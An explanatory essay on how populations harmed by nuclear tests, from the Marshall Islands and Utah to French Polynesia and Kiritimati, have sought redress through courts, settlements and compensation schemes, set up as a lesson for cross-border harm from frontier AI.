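# Compensating populations harmed by nuclear testing, and the lessons for cross-border harm from AI

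## Who was exposed to nuclear tests, and what redress can mean

Casey-Maslen and Østern (2025), in *Is it Safe?*, a study for the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, count 2,069 test explosions of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2017. About a quarter took place in the air, on the ground or under water, and these did most of the damage because nothing contained the radioactive debris. The testing states mostly picked deserts and islands far from their own capitals. People lived there or downwind, and many fell ill or lost their land. They have sought compensation for some seventy years through courts, treaties and special funds. Something similar could happen with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in a few countries build these systems, which can hurt people elsewhere who have no vote in those countries.

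The table gives the main sites, with Casey-Maslen and Østern's counts.

| Place | Testing state | Years | Tests | Who governed the people there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | United States | 1946–1958 | 67 | United States: occupier from 1944, UN trustee 1947–1986 |
| Continental US, mostly Nevada | United States | 1945–1992 | 945 | United States |
| Algerian Sahara | France | 1960–1966 | 17 | France until 1962, then independent Algeria |
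| French Polynesia | France | 1966–1996 | 193 | France, as an overseas territory |
| Australia | United Kingdom | 1952–1963 | 24 | Australia, already self-governing |
| Kiribati | United Kingdom, then United States | 1957–1962 | 33 | United Kingdom until 1979 |
| Kazakhstan, mostly Semipalatinsk | Soviet Union | 1949–1989 | 489 | Soviet Union |

This list includes 33 British tests in Australia and Kiribati. Most others include only 21 because they leave out the twelve Vixen B trials, which scattered plutonium over the Australian desert. The US government lists 66 tests in the Marshall Islands, one fewer than this list, because it records one balloon test under "Pacific Ocean".

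The last column matters most for compensation. People downwind of Nevada could at least vote for the Congress that paid for the tests, while the Marshallese could not. Australia's own government allowed Britain to test there. Independence later made Algerians, Marshallese, Kazakhs and the people of Kiribati legally foreigners to the government that had exposed them, which turned a grievance against their own rulers into a cross-border claim.

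### Castle Bravo, 1 March 1954

The best-documented exposure was in the Marshall Islands, a group of low coral atolls in the central Pacific. Bravo, the first shot in the Castle series of hydrogen bomb tests there, was expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

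Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, reconstructed the day of the Bravo test from the files of the military and scientific task force that ran it. Kunkle worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and Ristvet at a US defence agency. Before the first ten-megaton test, in 1952, an earlier task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Very little fallout turned up afterwards. The Castle planners, who were short of money, conveniently took this as a sign that evacuation was unnecessary and decided to avoid evacuating anybody.

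At midnight, less than seven hours before the shot, the forecasters told the commanders that the winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were light and variable. The worst case they could think of was a ten-knot wind from the west, blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll some 125 miles away. The commanders reckoned that debris would need 12 to 15 hours to get that far and would first sink into the trade winds, which blow the other way. According to *The Bravo Accident*, an account in an online archive of Marshallese nuclear documents, the forecasters downgraded the outlook for Bikini to unfavourable, and the task force sent its own ships 50 miles further out but did not move any islanders.

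The bomb went off at 06:45 on the reef at Bikini. On Rongelap people saw the flash, felt the heat and heard seven booms. From about 10:00 a pale powder began to fall. Billiet Edmond, the schoolteacher, let his pupils out at 11:30 and they walked out into it. Accounts differ on how much fell. Kunkle and Ristvet describe a dusting, based on interviews from that month, while the Marshall Islands chapter of *Is it Safe?* describes a layer five centimetres deep in which children played as if in snow.

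At 13:18 an automatic monitor detected radiation on Rongerik, the next atoll, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station. By 14:50 the reading had gone off the scale. This news reached the command ship at about 16:00, but it conflicted with a report of clean air from an aircraft that was supposed to be near Rongerik. The commanders learned days later that the aircraft had never been there. At 20:00, after a different aircraft had found contamination in the area, they asked for night surveys of the islands. The two survey orders then sat in the ship's radio room for about twelve hours. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by 21:00 on the first day the commanders knew enough to conclude that they would have to evacuate Rongerik and, by inference, Rongelap.

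A radiation officer reached Rongerik the next morning on a scheduled weather flight. On his own initiative, he began evacuating the American servicemen at 11:30, and the last left at 16:45. Dangerous levels on Rongelap were confirmed only at 13:40 that day, and the ships were hours away. Monitors landed there in the early evening and told people to wash and stay indoors. Jabwe, the island's health practitioner, had already closed the wells without waiting for advice. The destroyer *Philip* had the last people off Rongelap by 11:30 on 3 March, about 53 hours after the explosion and nearly 19 hours after the last serviceman left Rongerik. It collected 18 more from a fishing camp on Ailinginae, a neighbouring atoll. The people of Utrik (or Utirik), further east, waited until midday on 4 March, though a ship sent at once could have reached them the previous afternoon.

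US officials long attributed the fallout on Rongelap to the unexpected yield and a sudden change in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet, in a history that the US military published, reject the wind explanation. The low winds did shift, but the powder on Rongelap came from the head of the mushroom cloud, about 66 miles across, and the forecasters had assumed that debris at that height would stay up. Marshallese officials go much further and say that the United States irradiated the islanders deliberately, to study them. To an outsider, the lost messages and misplaced aircraft look more like confusion than intent, but the evidence for confusion comes from the task force's own files. In *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) suggests a formal truth-seeking body to settle the question.

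### Fallout, dose and the long delay

Fallout is radioactive material that a nuclear explosion scatters and that later settles on land, water and food. Bravo produced so much of it because it exploded at ground level. The fireball melted and crushed the coral beneath it, mixed the debris with the radioactive products of the explosion and carried it all upwards. Coarse grains fell within hours, while the finest dust spread around the world.

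Fallout on the ground irradiates the whole body from outside. Grains that stick to the skin burn it. On Rongelap, the burns appeared two to four weeks later and were worst on the tops of the feet. People also take in fallout through water and crops. Caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, is still the main source of radiation in food grown on the contaminated atolls.

Dose is the radiation a body absorbs, weighted for its effect on health and measured in millisieverts (mSv). The general international safety standard for the public is 1 mSv a year. The task force used an older unit, the milliroentgen, and roughly 100 milliroentgens equal 1 mSv. By that conversion, the people evacuated from Rongelap had received about 1,300 mSv, the servicemen on Rongerik about 780 and the people of Utrik about 170. These figures include only radiation from outside the body, not from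 anything they ate or drank.

The commanders did not evacuate Ailuk, an atoll south of Utrik with a listed population of 401. They expected a lifetime dose there of somewhat under 200 mSv, later revised to about 130, while the limit for their own staff was 39 mSv. Two ships were free, and Kunkle and Ristvet calculate that an evacuation on 4 March would have cut the dose by two-thirds. The commanders had some reason not to attempt it, since surf had nearly overturned two rafts at Utrik and an accident could have killed somebody, and they believed that such a dose would cause no medical problems. The number of people harmed by Bravo depends on whether Ailuk is included. *The Bravo Accident* lists 239 Marshallese, 28 servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kunkle and Ristvet give about 665 overexposed residents, which is exactly the sum of their 236 evacuees, the 401 people on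 Ailuk and the 28 servicemen.

The commanders had in mind the medical problems that appear quickly. A high dose of radiation causes nausea, hair loss and a fall in blood cells within days or weeks, and by late April 1954 the Rongelap people were recovering from these. Radiation also damages DNA, and a damaged cell may lead to a tumour years or decades later, or never. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but does not determine whether a particular person will get it. Children are at the greatest risk, with infants about four times as sensitive as middle-aged adults, and girls more sensitive than boys.

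A tumour caused by fallout looks the same under the microscope as any other, so scientists can only estimate how many extra cases to expect in a whole population. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*, a 2005 briefing for US lawmakers, includes the US National Cancer Institute's 2004 estimate for 14,000 exposed Marshallese. The institute expected the tests to cause about 530 cancers on top of 5,600 that would have occurred anyway. That is about one cancer in twelve, and nobody can identify which ones the tests caused. Fifty years after the Bravo test, doctors had yet to diagnose about half the total.

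Another estimate from the same institute is much lower overall. It attributes up to 1.6 per cent of cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970 to fallout, but 55 per cent among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and Ailinginae, according to a press article held by the National Security Archive. This difference causes most of the difficulty with compensation, because a civil court normally asks whether the defendant more probably than not caused the injury. On these figures, a cancer patient from Rongelap just passes that test, while nearly everyone else fails it, including people whose cancers were caused by fallout.

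Applying the same arithmetic to the whole world, Casey-Maslen and Østern expect at least two million cancer deaths over time from atmospheric testing. The figure comes from multiplying a tiny risk by billions of people, so it depends heavily on the assumption that any dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer. Radiation-protection bodies make that assumption, but no count of actual deaths could confirm the total.

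### What the islanders agreed to

The US government declared Bikini its "final choice" of test site on 24 January 1946, and only afterwards asked the inhabitants. Commodore Ben Wyatt told them they would be leaving for the good of mankind and could return in the near future. Their leader, King Juda, answered, "We will go believing that everything is in the hands of God." On 7 March the Navy shipped 167 people to Rongerik, an atoll with too little food. Two years later, when they were close to starving, it moved them again. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable. Some families went back, but caesium built up in their bodies and they had to leave again in 1978. The atoll still has no permanent population.

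OHCHR calls it a matter of considerable dispute whether any of this amounted to consent. The Bikinians did say yes, but to an occupying power that had already made up its mind. The modern standard of free, prior and informed consent comes from a 2007 UN declaration, so one should be careful about using it to judge 1946. It is hardly needed here, because the Bikinians thought they were lending their home for a short time, and that is not what happened. Nobody asked the people of Rongelap, Utrik or Ailuk anything.

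From April 1947 the islands were a UN trust territory, and the United States had formally undertaken to protect the inhabitants' health and rights. Trusteeship also allowed the Marshallese to petition the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories and included the United States. On 6 May 1954, nine weeks after Bravo, they asked it to have the tests stopped at once or, if the tests were "absolutely necessary", to have every possible precaution taken. The United States set off another bomb the following week, while the petition was still pending.

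In July the American representative told the Council that his government could not do these experiments with less danger anywhere else under US jurisdiction, and that everyone exposed had been restored to health. The second claim could only have been true of the early injuries, since any cancers would take years to appear. The Council accepted both claims, and its resolution recommended that, if the United States thought further tests necessary, it should take precautions so that no inhabitants were "again endangered". After a second petition in 1956, the United States gave the same assurances and the Council passed a resolution reaffirming the first. The United States then carried out 49 more tests in the islands.

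The Marshallese government describes these two resolutions as the only times a UN body has specifically authorised nuclear explosions. Strictly speaking, the Council recommended safeguards and left the United States to decide whether the tests were necessary, though this distinction made little difference to the people living there.

### The forms redress can take

Redress means putting a wrong right, as far as possible. Its forms differ in who decides the amount, whether the payer admits a legal duty, and whether the victim can still sue afterwards.

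Damages are money that a court or tribunal orders a wrongdoer to pay in proportion to the loss. To win them, claimants need a court with power over the defendant and usually proof that the defendant caused the harm. People harmed by nuclear testing have seldom had both.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had spent between $520 million and $550 million on test-related help in the Marshall Islands by about 2004. Roughly half of this was ex gratia, meaning that Congress chose to pay it without admitting any duty to do so. Nobody could have sued for that half, and OHCHR does not count such payments as reparation for a violated right.

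When two governments settle a claim, one may accept a lump sum and in return give up its own citizens' right to sue. The Marshall Islands did this in the Section 177 Agreement of 1986, for $150 million from the United States.

A statutory scheme pays anyone who meets conditions set by law, without requiring a lawsuit. The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) covers people made ill by tests or uranium work inside the United States, and France's Morin law covers victims of the French tests. *Uncompensated Harm* (Pollen, Kanhoush and colleagues, 2026) puts RECA's payments at nearly $2.9 billion and the Morin law's at €90.8 million to 1,026 people. The schemes cover different populations under different rules, so the totals alone are a poor guide to which is more generous.

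Health care can matter more than cash where disease takes decades to appear. The Marshall Islands has no cancer specialist, radiotherapy or chemotherapy, and sends patients abroad. Clean-up, or remediation, lowers the radiation dose people would get from living on the land but rarely restores it. On Enewetak, the other Marshallese test atoll, American crews scraped contaminated topsoil off some of the islands between 1978 and 1980. This also removed nutrients, and coconuts and breadfruit there no longer grow as they did.

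An apology is the cheapest form of redress, but no nuclear-armed state has formally apologised for the harm its tests caused, according to Casey-Maslen and Østern. The US government has apologised to its own citizens for radiation experiments on them, but that apology did not include the Marshallese. In 2021 President Macron spoke of France's "debt" for the tests in French Polynesia and conceded that those from 1966 to 1974 were not at all clean.

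## How the harm was recorded, withheld and admitted

Most claims for compensation depend on showing where the fallout landed and how much of it reached the claimant. The testing states took nearly all the measurements and kept most of them secret. The people affected usually saw the data decades later, often after their government had signed away their claims or their own case had failed.

### Patients and data in the Marshall Islands

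A week after Bravo, a medical team led by Eugene Cronkite, a US Navy doctor, began examining the evacuated islanders for Project 4.1, a study of how people respond to radiation from fallout. The same doctors treated the burns and collected the data. Their first reports were secret, but the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, published a version in 1956. Brookhaven, a US government laboratory, continued the examinations for decades.

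Much of the Marshallese suspicion that the exposure was deliberate rests on a list of Castle projects dated November 1953, which includes Project 4.1 although Bravo was still four months away. US officials say somebody added the entry after the shot. In 1995, a presidential advisory committee on human radiation experiments reported that it had found no evidence of deliberate exposure, but that some of the research on the islanders, including work with radioactive tracers, offered them no medical benefit.

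In 1957 the US government declared Rongelap "perfectly safe for human habitation" and took its people home. OHCHR quotes a remark from the time that their return would "afford most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The remark doesn't prove that they were sent back to be studied, but the government that judged the atoll safe also stood to gain data from having people live there, and the islanders had no readings of their own to check its judgement. By 1985 they no longer trusted that judgement and asked to leave, and a Greenpeace ship moved them.

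Much the same happened with the return to Bikini. Some Bikinians doubted the American assurance of 1968 that the atoll was safe, and stayed away. In 1975 the Bikinians sued in a US court to get a full radiological survey, which took years to arrange. Meanwhile, Brookhaven's staff were measuring the residents with whole-body counters, which detect radioactivity inside a living person, and the caesium readings kept rising until the evacuation of 1978. The monitoring showed that the resettlement had failed, but only by detecting caesium that the residents had already absorbed.

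Many of the relevant American files became public only in the 1990s, after the Section 177 Agreement had settled all Marshallese claims, including future ones. In 2000 the Marshall Islands asked Congress for more money, citing newly declassified information. A State Department working group concluded in 2004 that the petition did not meet the agreement's criteria, and OHCHR reported in 2024 that Congress had not acted on it. Under agreements in force since May 2024, the United States will provide $10 million to make documents it has already handed over easier to find and use, and it may attach any terms it chooses to the money.

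### An inquiry in Australia, buried waste in Algeria

Unlike the Marshallese, Australians had a government of their own that could call witnesses and press Britain for papers. A Royal Commission under James McClelland, a former judge and senator, sat in 1984 and 1985 and heard evidence in London and the outback.

One of its main subjects was Totem 1, a British test at Emu Field in October 1953. Aboriginal families at Wallatinna, more than 100 miles away, remembered a black mist rolling over their camp and people falling sick. The commission found that the British had fired the bomb in winds that their own earlier study had shown to be unsuitable, and had set the firing criteria without considering the people at Wallatinna. It accepted that the mist had occurred and might have made some people temporarily ill, but did not find enough evidence to link it to any lasting injury. Thirty years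 after the test, the commission could still establish fault, but it could establish little about the damage because nobody had measured those families' exposure or followed their health.

The commission also criticised Australia's safety committee. It concluded that Ernest Titterton, a British-born physicist who became the committee's chairman, had been willing to conceal information from the Australian government when that suited Britain. The same could happen in any host country that relies on a few experts with close ties to the visiting programme.

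Algeria has had no comparable inquiry. When the French army left its Saharan test sites in the 1960s, it buried contaminated equipment in the desert. In 2020 two French campaign groups, ICAN France and the Observatoire des armements, tried to list what is buried there in *Sous le sable, la radioactivité!* and asked France to disclose the locations. French archive law has been an obstacle since 2008, because it permanently closes any file that could help someone design, build or locate a nuclear weapon, and files about buried debris may well contain such details.

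The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, sent a team to the sites in 1999 at Algeria's request. It found little contamination across most of the area and recommended restricting access to the worst places. These findings are reassuring about the ground the team sampled, but they are much weaker evidence about pits whose locations may be recorded only in the French archives.

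### Two sets of doses for French Polynesia

France's compensation committee, CIVEN, can refuse a claimant whose dose stayed below 1 mSv a year, so whoever estimates the dose can influence who is compensated. CIVEN uses tables drawn up in 2006 by the military division of France's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), the agency that designed the bombs. CIVEN says that international experts commissioned by the IAEA validated the tables. Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed (2021), in *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests*, checked the experts' report and found that the experts had assumed the French data and calculations were correct.

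Philippe and his co-authors had hundreds of documents that France declassified in 2013, including measurements from the 1960s and 1970s. For three tests, they followed the CEA's calculations step by step and replaced inputs that the documents contradicted. They also used a weather model to trace the clouds from the tests over islands that had no monitoring station.

Fallout from the first test, Aldebaran, on 2 July 1966 reached the Gambier Islands less than eleven hours later. A visiting French minister left before the cloud arrived, but nobody warned the inhabitants. Officials who went to measure the contamination suggested that it might be necessary to understate the doses to keep the islanders' trust. In its highest estimate, the CEA assumed that people had drunk from the main village's stream. But many households drank rainwater from their roofs, and it had rained just after the fallout.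 Correcting this and a few smaller points raises the estimated maximum dose for a small child from 9.4 to 24.6 mSv.

To estimate doses from the Rigel test in September 1966, the CEA relied mainly on a single rain measurement. Two documents give different values for it, and the CEA used the lower. It also assumed that people on Tureia atoll drank half as much water as other Polynesians. Changing these and one other assumption raises the estimated maximum dose there ten- to twentyfold. The higher estimate is also uncertain, because few measurements exist and Philippe and colleagues have to rely on the same sparse data as the CEA.

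The third case, the Centaure test, affects far more people. On 17 July 1974 the cloud rose to 5,200 metres instead of the predicted 8,500 and reached Tahiti two days later. Again nobody warned the population. The CEA later counted only one day's fallout at the island's monitoring station, although more fell over the following days. Its 2006 calculation also put fallout around Papeete, the capital, at 0.13 times the level at the station. The original 1974 map shows up to 0.3 times, but the copies in later government reports show at most 0.2.

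Philippe and colleagues put the adult dose around Papeete at 0.94 mSv, up from the official 0.45, with an upper bound of 1.10. About 80,000 people lived there, roughly two-thirds of the territory's population. The new estimates could therefore raise the number of people above the 1 mSv threshold from about 11,000 to about 110,000. Children over one year old exceed the threshold on the central estimate, but adults exceed it only near the upper bound. The CEA has stood by its own reconstruction.

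### Britain's missing blood counts

In Britain, former servicemen have pressed hardest for the test records. The records are also relevant to the roughly 250 villagers who were living on Kiritimati (Christmas Island), now part of Kiribati, during the Grapple hydrogen bomb tests of the late 1950s.

For decades the Ministry of Defence maintained that no fallout had fallen on populated areas. It relied on a 1993 report from its Atomic Weapons Establishment. In 2014 government scientists reviewed that report and found it "incomplete and, in some cases, factually inaccurate", according to the historians Hill and Hogg (2026) in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*. Instruments on Kiritimati had recorded radiation at up to seven times the normal background level. The reviewers warned that the readings could be used against official statements, and the review stayed secret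 until 2026. Hill and Hogg say whistleblowers leaked it, while a House of Lords question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Veterans* (2026) refers to a release under freedom of information law.

A week at seven times background would add roughly a tenth of a millisievert, a smaller dose than the multiple suggests. This leaves out anything people ate or drank, and the review also contains evidence of contaminated fish. Hill and Hogg make the narrower argument that the readings would have been enough to raise a reasonable doubt in the veteran's favour, which is all a British war pension requires. Tribunals turned veterans down without seeing the readings.

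The ministry had meanwhile built a database of test records, called Merlin, to help it defend a group action by almost 1,000 veterans. It holds over 28,000 files. The veterans' side had nothing comparable. The journalist Susie Boniface later discovered what Merlin contained, which led to its release from 2025 onwards.

Army Historical Branch's *Blood and Urine Monitoring Arrangements for British Army Participants in Nuclear Tests*, which the ministry published in July 2026, examines a sample of 350 files and scales the results up to about 7,000 soldiers. It estimates that about 2,360 men should have had a blood count before deployment, and that files survive to show one for about 1,010. Some of the rest never had one, but in a probable 484 cases officials had taken a man's medical records out of his file to process his pension claim and never put them back.

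Historians at the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch looked for the medical records of 316 men and found records for only 65, of which 34 included a blood count. Their report, *The Nuclear Test Veteran Record Discovery Exercise*, also records that officials mistakenly destroyed six of the sampled files in 2023. For the Royal Navy, *Inside the MOD’s Nuclear Test Records Disaster*, by the campaign group LABRATS, cites 20 blood counts in 270 files and at least 47 destroyed records, ten of them destroyed in 2025 during the review. The ministry halted all such destruction that November.

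LABRATS calls the missing blood count results a cover-up, while the service historians describe poor filing and inconsistent orders. A 1957 paper gives some support for a legal motive, as it lists one purpose of the counts as excluding men with existing conditions and being able to prove it if they later claimed damages. But senior RAF doctors thought the counts scientifically worthless, and an Army medical adviser notes that a normal count does not show that someone is healthy. The missing results would probably have proved little about any one man's cancer. Their absence did more harm to the ministry's credibility, especially as a minister, Tobias Ellwood, had told Parliament in 2018 that the ministry could find no information about such testing. Ellwood now says that he misled Parliament inadvertently, and in September 2026 he accused the ministry of "an absolute cover-up" (Wilson, 2026,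 *Ministry of Defence withheld information about nuclear test veterans' records, ex-minister claims*). The ministry replied that it had published its findings in full.

On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel under Bishop James Jones, who chaired the panel on the Hillsborough football disaster. The Prime Minister's Office's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long* (2026) describes it as a non-statutory inquiry, so it cannot compel witnesses to appear. A pending law would place a duty of candour on officials, and Burnham expects departments to act in that spirit straight away. The panel aims to publish an interim report by October 2027, 75 years after the first British test.

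Nobody has yet said whether the panel will cover the people who lived near the test sites. Boniface (2026) reports in *Ministry of Defence (MoD) finally admits ‘extensive’ human radiation experiments* that the July review left out civilians and indigenous people. Burnham's statement to Parliament dealt with servicemen and their families. The terms of reference are due by January.

### How many people fell ill

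Even with better records, the number of people the tests made ill remains uncertain. In 2004, the US National Cancer Institute responded quickly to a request from Congress with an estimate of about 530 extra cancers in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at the institute replaced that estimate in 2010 with a much fuller calculation in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout*, by Land, Bouville and colleagues.

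Land and colleagues studied 24,783 people, comprising everyone born before 1948 and living in the Marshall Islands, plus those born from 1948 to 1970. Their colleagues had already reconstructed doses from external radiation and contaminated food for each inhabited atoll, by year and age. Land and colleagues multiplied these doses by the risk per unit of dose for each organ, using risk figures drawn largely from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They estimated about 170 extra cancers, on top of some 10,600 that would have occurred anyway. This was less than a third of the 2004 estimate, even though the population was considerably larger.

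The institute estimates that 55 per cent of cancers on Rongelap and Ailinginae were due to fallout, with a range from 28 to 69 per cent. At the lower end, even those patients would fail a civil court's test. For Utrik the estimate is 10 per cent, with a range from about 2 to 22.

The anthropologists Barbara Rose Johnston and Holly Barker object to counting cancers alone. Their *Consequential Damages of Nuclear War* (2008) draws on declassified files and on Rongelap women's accounts of miscarriages and severe birth defects. The cancer model leaves out these harms by design, so it cannot refute the accounts. Without a comparison group, though, the accounts do not establish how common these harms were.

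In a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Florent de Vathaire and colleagues compared 395 people in French Polynesia who had had thyroid cancer with 555 who had not. They estimated each person's thyroid dose before the age of 15 from declassified French reports and from interviews about diet and residence. They found no significant link between dose and cancer overall. A link appeared when they left out the smallest tumours, but they doubted it because it fitted poorly with their earlier work. They projected that the tests would cause 29 thyroid cancers (range 8 to 97) over the population's lifetime, about 2 per cent of all thyroid cancers there.

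The study's dose estimates may be wrong. Philippe and colleagues had already shown how much an estimate can change depending on which cistern is used, and interviews about childhood meals decades earlier add more errors. Random errors like these tend to make a real link between dose and cancer harder to detect. The study also covered only one type of cancer, while the Morin law lists 23.

Even so, the low count is compatible with 110,000 people being newly eligible. If each of them received 1 mSv, the standard risk factor of about 5 per cent per 1,000 mSv implies about six extra cancers. Some received much more, but they lived on thinly populated islands. Philippe and colleagues show that far more people may qualify for compensation than France assumed, but not that the tests made far more people ill.

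The British figures have the same problem. Burnham told Parliament in *PM statement on Nuclear Test Veterans* (2026) that the veterans had suffered cancers far above the expected rate and that the damage had passed to their descendants. The main government-backed study, last updated in 2022, compared about 21,000 test participants with a similar number of other servicemen and found that the participants' death rate was about 2 per cent higher, with a larger excess for some leukaemias. Boniface reports that government health studies left out more than 5,000 test veterans, which could matter if those men had the highest doses. Researchers at Brunel University sequenced the genomes of 30 veterans' families and 30 comparison families, and reported in 2022 that the veterans' children had no more new mutations than the other children. A sample of sixty families could miss a modest effect, but the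 result does not support the large one Burnham described.

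## Court cases against the states that tested

Few people who sued over nuclear tests got to argue about radiation doses, because most lost earlier on whether the court could hear their case.

The main obstacle to these cases is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The rule also applies in foreign courts, which normally cannot judge another country's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld it even for massacres by German forces in wartime Italy, so a suit in an Algerian court would have little chance of holding France to account for the Saharan tests. People harmed abroad therefore usually have to sue in the testing state's own courts, where they can claim only to the extent its legislature allows.

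### Fallout in Utah

In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the US Congress gave general consent for people to sue the government over the negligence of federal employees, much as they could sue a private employer. But the Act exempts any "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law left to officials' judgement, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

Utah's sheep ranchers sued first, after losing large numbers of animals following the Nevada tests of 1953. A federal judge ruled for the government in 1956. The same judge reviewed the case in the 1980s and concluded that the government had committed fraud on the court, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). The ranchers still could not get their case reopened.

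In August 1979 people living downwind began a much larger suit, in which nearly 1,200 claimants blamed fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries. Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah tried 24 of the claims as test cases, heard 98 witnesses over 13 weeks and took another 17 months to decide. In *Allen v. United States* (1984), he found for the claimants in nine cases and for the government in 14, and left one open. He asked whether fallout had been a substantial factor in each cancer, and did not require proof that it had more probably than not caused the disease. He was prepared to infer that it had been a substantial factor if the government had carelessly raised the risk for an identifiable group and a member of that group later developed a disease that radiation can cause.

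Jenkins found that officials had been careless in measuring the fallout and informing the public. They gave radiation badges to only some residents and made no systematic attempt to measure how much radiation people had absorbed. They also decided not to test milk, the main route by which radioactive iodine reaches children, "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

To get round the exemption, Jenkins separated the decision to hold the tests, which he accepted as policy, from the work of carrying them out safely. While the case was on its way to appeal, the US Supreme Court rejected that kind of distinction in a dispute over aircraft inspections. It held that the exemption depends on the nature of a decision, not the rank of the person making it. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Utah, then overturned all nine awards. The judges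 noted that nobody had identified an occasion when test staff ignored a specific instruction. The claimants argued only that the government could have made better plans, which the court thought "probably correct" but insufficient.

The court had a serious reason for its decision. Officials in the 1950s had weighed public safety against what they saw as a national necessity, and a judge who awarded damages thirty years later would be repeating that judgment without any responsibility for defence. The Supreme Court had already applied the same rule in 1953 to an explosion of fertiliser that the government was shipping abroad to help feed countries after the war, so judges had not invented it to protect nuclear weapons.

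Monroe McKay, one of the three appeal judges, agreed with the result only because he felt bound by the Supreme Court. He wrote that the old rule that the king can do no wrong survived in "all but the most trivial of matters". He argued that the whole country had benefited from the tests while a few cancer patients had borne the harm. He also pointed out that the government can lose its protection from lawsuits when staff depart from an approved plan. This gives agencies a bad incentive to write thin safety plans, because the government stays protected as long as staff follow them.

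The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 1988. McKay had written that only Congress could help, and in 1990 Congress passed RECA. Wayne Owens, a Utah congressman, sponsored the bill, though a House committee removed the payments to the ranchers. The suit failed in court but probably helped to win payments for many people downwind, who, unlike the Marshallese, could vote for members of Congress. Also in 1987, another federal appeals court dismissed suits by people who had taken part in the tests, partly because the 1946 Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country.

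### A settlement that closed the American courts

Marshallese landowners had a better legal route than the cancer patients in Utah. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Tucker Act of 1887 lets owners sue for it. They don't have to prove negligence or trace a disease to its cause.

In 1981 and 1982 about 5,000 islanders filed 14 suits under that law, claiming damages that ranged from $450 million to $600 million. The people of Bikini argued that the United States had taken their atoll and that, by moving them in 1946, it had made an implied contract to look after them. The government replied that the court had no power to hear the claims and that the islanders had filed them too late. In 1984 and 1985 the court rejected most of these objections. It dismissed Enewetak's property claim as too late but let its contract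 claim proceed, along with the property claims of Bikini and the downwind atolls.

Those cases never came to trial. The Section 177 Agreement, which took effect in October 1986, barred every US court from hearing claims related to the tests. A year later, Judge Harkins of the U.S. Claims Court dismissed the suits in *Juda v. United States*. He reasoned that Congress can withdraw its consent to be sued at any time, and that the agreement had given the islanders an alternative by providing for the Nuclear Claims Tribunal. The islanders argued that Congress could replace the courts only with a body sure to pay adequate compensation. Harkins called the objection premature and held that nobody could challenge the new procedure "until it has run its course".

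Harkins had more difficulty with the islanders' argument that the Republic of the Marshall Islands could not have settled claims from the 1940s and 1950s because it did not exist then. Under international law a state can normally take up a claim only for people who were already its nationals when they suffered the harm. Harkins accepted the islanders' account of the law but thought its application to a country emerging from trusteeship was new and unresolved. He decided he did not need to resolve it, since Congress had removed the court's power to hear the claims in any case.

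The islanders appealed, but in *People of Enewetak, Rongelap, and Other Marshall Islands Atolls v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit refused to intervene on "mere speculation" that the tribunal might prove inadequate. The Bikinians had already dropped out. The same court's *Bikini v. United States* (1988) records that Congress had voted $90 million over five years for their resettlement, on conditions that included giving up the case. Congress was evidently willing to pay to end the lawsuit, even though no judge had ruled that the United States owed them anything.

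In 2000 and 2001 the tribunal awarded the people of Enewetak $385.9 million and the people of Bikini $563.3 million, but it had the money to pay less than one per cent of these awards. Both groups sued again in 2006. Their 1987 suits had come too early to show that the compensation was inadequate, but now the shortfall was documented. The Federal Circuit ruled against them in January 2009 in *People of Bikini v. United States*, holding that the wording of the agreement left it no power to hear the claim, however little the tribunal had paid. The judges did not address Harkins's remark about waiting for the procedure to finish.

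The Enewetak claimants again questioned whether the Marshallese government had the right to settle their claims. The court called this a political question, which the US Constitution leaves to the President and Congress because they decide which foreign governments to recognise. The judges admitted that their "sense of justice" made it hard to turn the case away.

The islanders asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Elena Kagan, then U.S. Solicitor General, opposed them. Her brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *John v. United States/People of Bikini v. United States*, makes a good case for the settlement. Governments often pay a fixed sum to settle claims by another country's citizens, and they would have little reason to do so if courts could reopen the deal. The United States had paid the $150 million it promised and had never agreed to pay whatever a Marshallese tribunal might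 award. Kagan compared that tribunal to the American commission that divides settlement money from foreign governments among U.S. claimants. The Marshallese had approved the whole package in a 1983 vote with UN observers. She added that if a trust territory could not settle old claims on its way to self-government, such territories would find it harder to negotiate an end to trusteeship.

The islanders' lawyers had also conceded in the lower court that Congress may close the courts to claims that a valid settlement has ended. The case then depended almost entirely on whether this settlement was valid, which no American court would examine. The United States had still been the islands' trustee when the two sides negotiated, and the US President and Congress then made the final decision on whether the Marshallese government had been competent to release the United States from the claims. A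 vote on a package that also included self-government is weaker evidence of consent to the settlement than Kagan suggested.

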